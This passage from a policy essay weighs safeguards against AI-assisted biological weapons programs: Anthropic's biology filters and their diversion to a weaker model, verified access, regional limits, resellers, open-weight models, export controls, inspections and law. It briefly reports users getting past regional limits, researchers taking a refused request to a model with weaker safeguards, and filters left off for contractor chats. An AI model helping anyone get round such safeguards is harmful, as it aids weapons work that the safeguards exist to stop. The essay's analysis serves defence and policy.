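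The second day comes closest to troubleshooting, because participants tried to improve imperfect plans. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having an extra day. Also, nobody had tried to carry out the plans, while a struggling program has to explain a real failure.

The researchers deliberately left out people with medium or high skill. They note that developers' safety frameworks largely call for tests on non-experts, so a company can follow its own policy and learn nothing about trained teams. If the claim about struggling programs is right, developers should also run trials with small trained teams and decide beforehand how large a gain would warrant stronger safeguards.

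### Blocking dual-use questions

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 that blocks almost all biology questions. When a filter detects one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, handles it instead. The launch quickly drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Most everyday questions about health and education now get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules are still blocked, so professional biologists and drug developers still cannot use Fable for much of their work.

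Anthropic gives state programs as one reason for accepting this drawback. It cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs, which advanced models could speed up. It also argues that skilled people can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The subject of a question often does not reveal its purpose. Research on toxic parts of snake venom, for instance, led to a drug for high blood pressure.

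Filters aimed at known weapons mainly hinder novices. Blocking dual-use questions hinders weapons programs more, because trained people ask these specialised questions. In the 2026 cases, the filters that let most of the venom and toxin research through were the narrower kind, aimed at known weapons. Broader blocking would mostly hinder honest scientists, who far outnumber weapons developers.

The benefit of diverting a dual-use question to a weaker model depends on how much worse that model is. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures laboratory troubleshooting, Anthropic reports 55% for Opus 5 and 59% for Mythos 5. A gap that small suggests that diverting the question may not make the troubleshooting advice much worse, although the models may differ more on long projects.

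Filters also have to be switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biology filters had not covered 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. An organisation is more likely than a lone novice to be able to exploit such a gap.

### Verified access and regional limits

Verified access is meant to reduce the burden on honest scientists. A company checks who researchers are and what they work on, then gives them a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes such a program, which the company was setting up with the US government for Mythos-class models. In November Anthropic said it had recently expanded the program. Scientists who have not joined must use weaker models for professional work in biology and chemistry.

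These credential checks are more likely to stop novices, who usually have no laboratory, publications or employer to show. A state program may have all three. Its scientists could even pass while describing their research honestly if, like many at Biopreparat, they did not know its purpose. To keep programs out, a company would also have to look into an institute's funding and connections, as Koblentz would do before judging the 2026 cases.

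RAND proposes something similar for biological data. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants tiered access that would let only legitimate scientists reach the data most open to misuse. Much of this data is now freely available, and restricting it could slow medical research.

Regional limits target states. Gounder lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. These limits do little to stop novices, who can live anywhere, and they shut out ordinary scientists along with weapons developers. The 2026 cases showed that determined users could get past the limits.

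The US government has also applied export controls to AI models themselves. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on 12 June 2026 after an export-control directive. HLTH (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had restored access. Such controls could deny a foreign program the newest hosted model, but they cannot take back models people have already downloaded.

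### Threat reports, resellers and open-weight models

Banning an account may stop a novice, who may lose interest, but a program has more reason to continue somewhere else. Gounder reports that after Claude refused to help with the chikungunya application, the researchers took the request to another AI model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say which model or whether it answered.

Sharing information between companies therefore matters more against weapons programs than against novices. Public reports help governments and researchers understand the problem, but they may not help another company recognise a particular group. Anthropic's September report ran to 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, but it did not name the institutions or countries in the biology cases. Companies would need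 to share such details privately with one another or with governments. They would also need to be careful, because a mistaken report could lead every company to block an innocent scientist.

Resellers and other intermediaries weaken all of these measures, because a developer knows less about people who reach its model through somebody else's service. Developers could require resellers to check their customers and report suspicious use, but would then depend on how well the resellers did so. This weakness matters more for weapons programs, which can spend time and money finding a supplier.

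Open-weight models limit safeguards more firmly, because a developer cannot verify or ban people who run a model on their own computers. Safeguards on hosted models therefore do least to stop a patient program with its own equipment. Anthropic makes the related point that, when developers compete, the overall danger depends on what several of them do, so one company's restraint cannot keep it low.

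### Export controls and inspections

Some of the measures most relevant to struggling programs do not involve AI. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that governments should make it harder for programs to acquire expertise and to fit their separate stages together. On this view, disruption sets a program back even if the program can replace everything it loses.

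Export controls force a secret program to buy from many suppliers. The equipment it gets may be incompatible or poorly suited, so staff have to do extra research and experiments, which can expose further gaps in their knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants more help for countries with weak export controls, through an American assistance program and projects under a UN resolution on keeping such weapons from non-state groups.

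AI could weaken this effect, because working out how to use unsuitable equipment is a form of troubleshooting. If mismatched parts would delay a program by a year of experiments, and AI advice cut this by a quarter, the controls would still delay it by nine months. The delay would shrink much further only if AI could replace most of the experiments, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects that experts will still need to do them.

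Inspections can also disrupt a program without finding it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons but has no inspection system to check compliance. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants its members to adopt a verification system that includes site visits. The prospect of a visit can lead a program to stop work, move its equipment, or destroy documents and stocks. Such disruptions are especially damaging to biological work because living organisms are sensitive to changes in their surroundings.

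The histories of Aum and Libya considerably support this argument, because both interrupted their work for fear of discovery. But Aum started again, and the Israeli raid on Iraq's reactor led Saddam to expand his program. Disruption delays a program, and governments have to use the delay to change its leaders' minds or take away their means to continue.

Agreeing on inspections is also difficult. The United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention in 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Much of the equipment an inspector would see also has peaceful uses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument partly answers the objection about catching violators, because inspections could slow a program down even if they never caught anyone.

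Export controls and inspections mainly affect programs, which need large equipment, suppliers and buildings. A novice may have nothing for an inspector to visit. According to Owens, RAND's nine proposed measures address both programs and novices by limiting information and materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. They include better preparation for outbreaks, which RAND sees partly as deterrence. A state might decide against an attack that was likely to fail, but a novice might not make that calculation. Preparation would still reduce the harm from an outbreak, whoever caused it.

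Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against making new regulation of AI the first response. She wants research on what scientists can do with AI tools, where they get stuck, and how they solve the problem. Such research would supply much of the missing evidence about trained people, so it should appeal both to those who agree with her and to those who think she underestimates AI.

### What does the law require?

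Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed Anthropic's September report but pointed out that the company's efforts were voluntary. According to Gounder, he said no US government policy requires developers to evaluate advanced or biological AI models for biological risks to national security. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring such evaluations.

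Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act among the rules it must follow. The California law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but largely lets them choose their own tests. The European law requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. Neither specifically requires a trial with trained teams, so both allow a developer to concentrate on trials with novices.

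Anthropic (2026) proposed stricter rules, written mainly for the United States, in its June *Advanced AI Framework*. The largest developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The proposal also sets out ways for a government agency to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

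Outside evaluators could help assess the risks from both novices and weapons programs, especially if they recruited more experts than Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. But biological weapons are the only CBRN weapons among the four risks, so developers would not have to test whether their models help chemical or nuclear programs. The proposed tests also would not have to include trained people trying to fix something that has failed.

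Under the same proposal, developers would have to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. Anthropic defines these as the theft or malicious alteration of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain failures to control a model. A weapons team asking a chatbot why its test had failed would not count unless serious harm followed. A duty to report suspected weapons work before any serious harm would be more useful against struggling programs, because a government could then act while the program was still failing.
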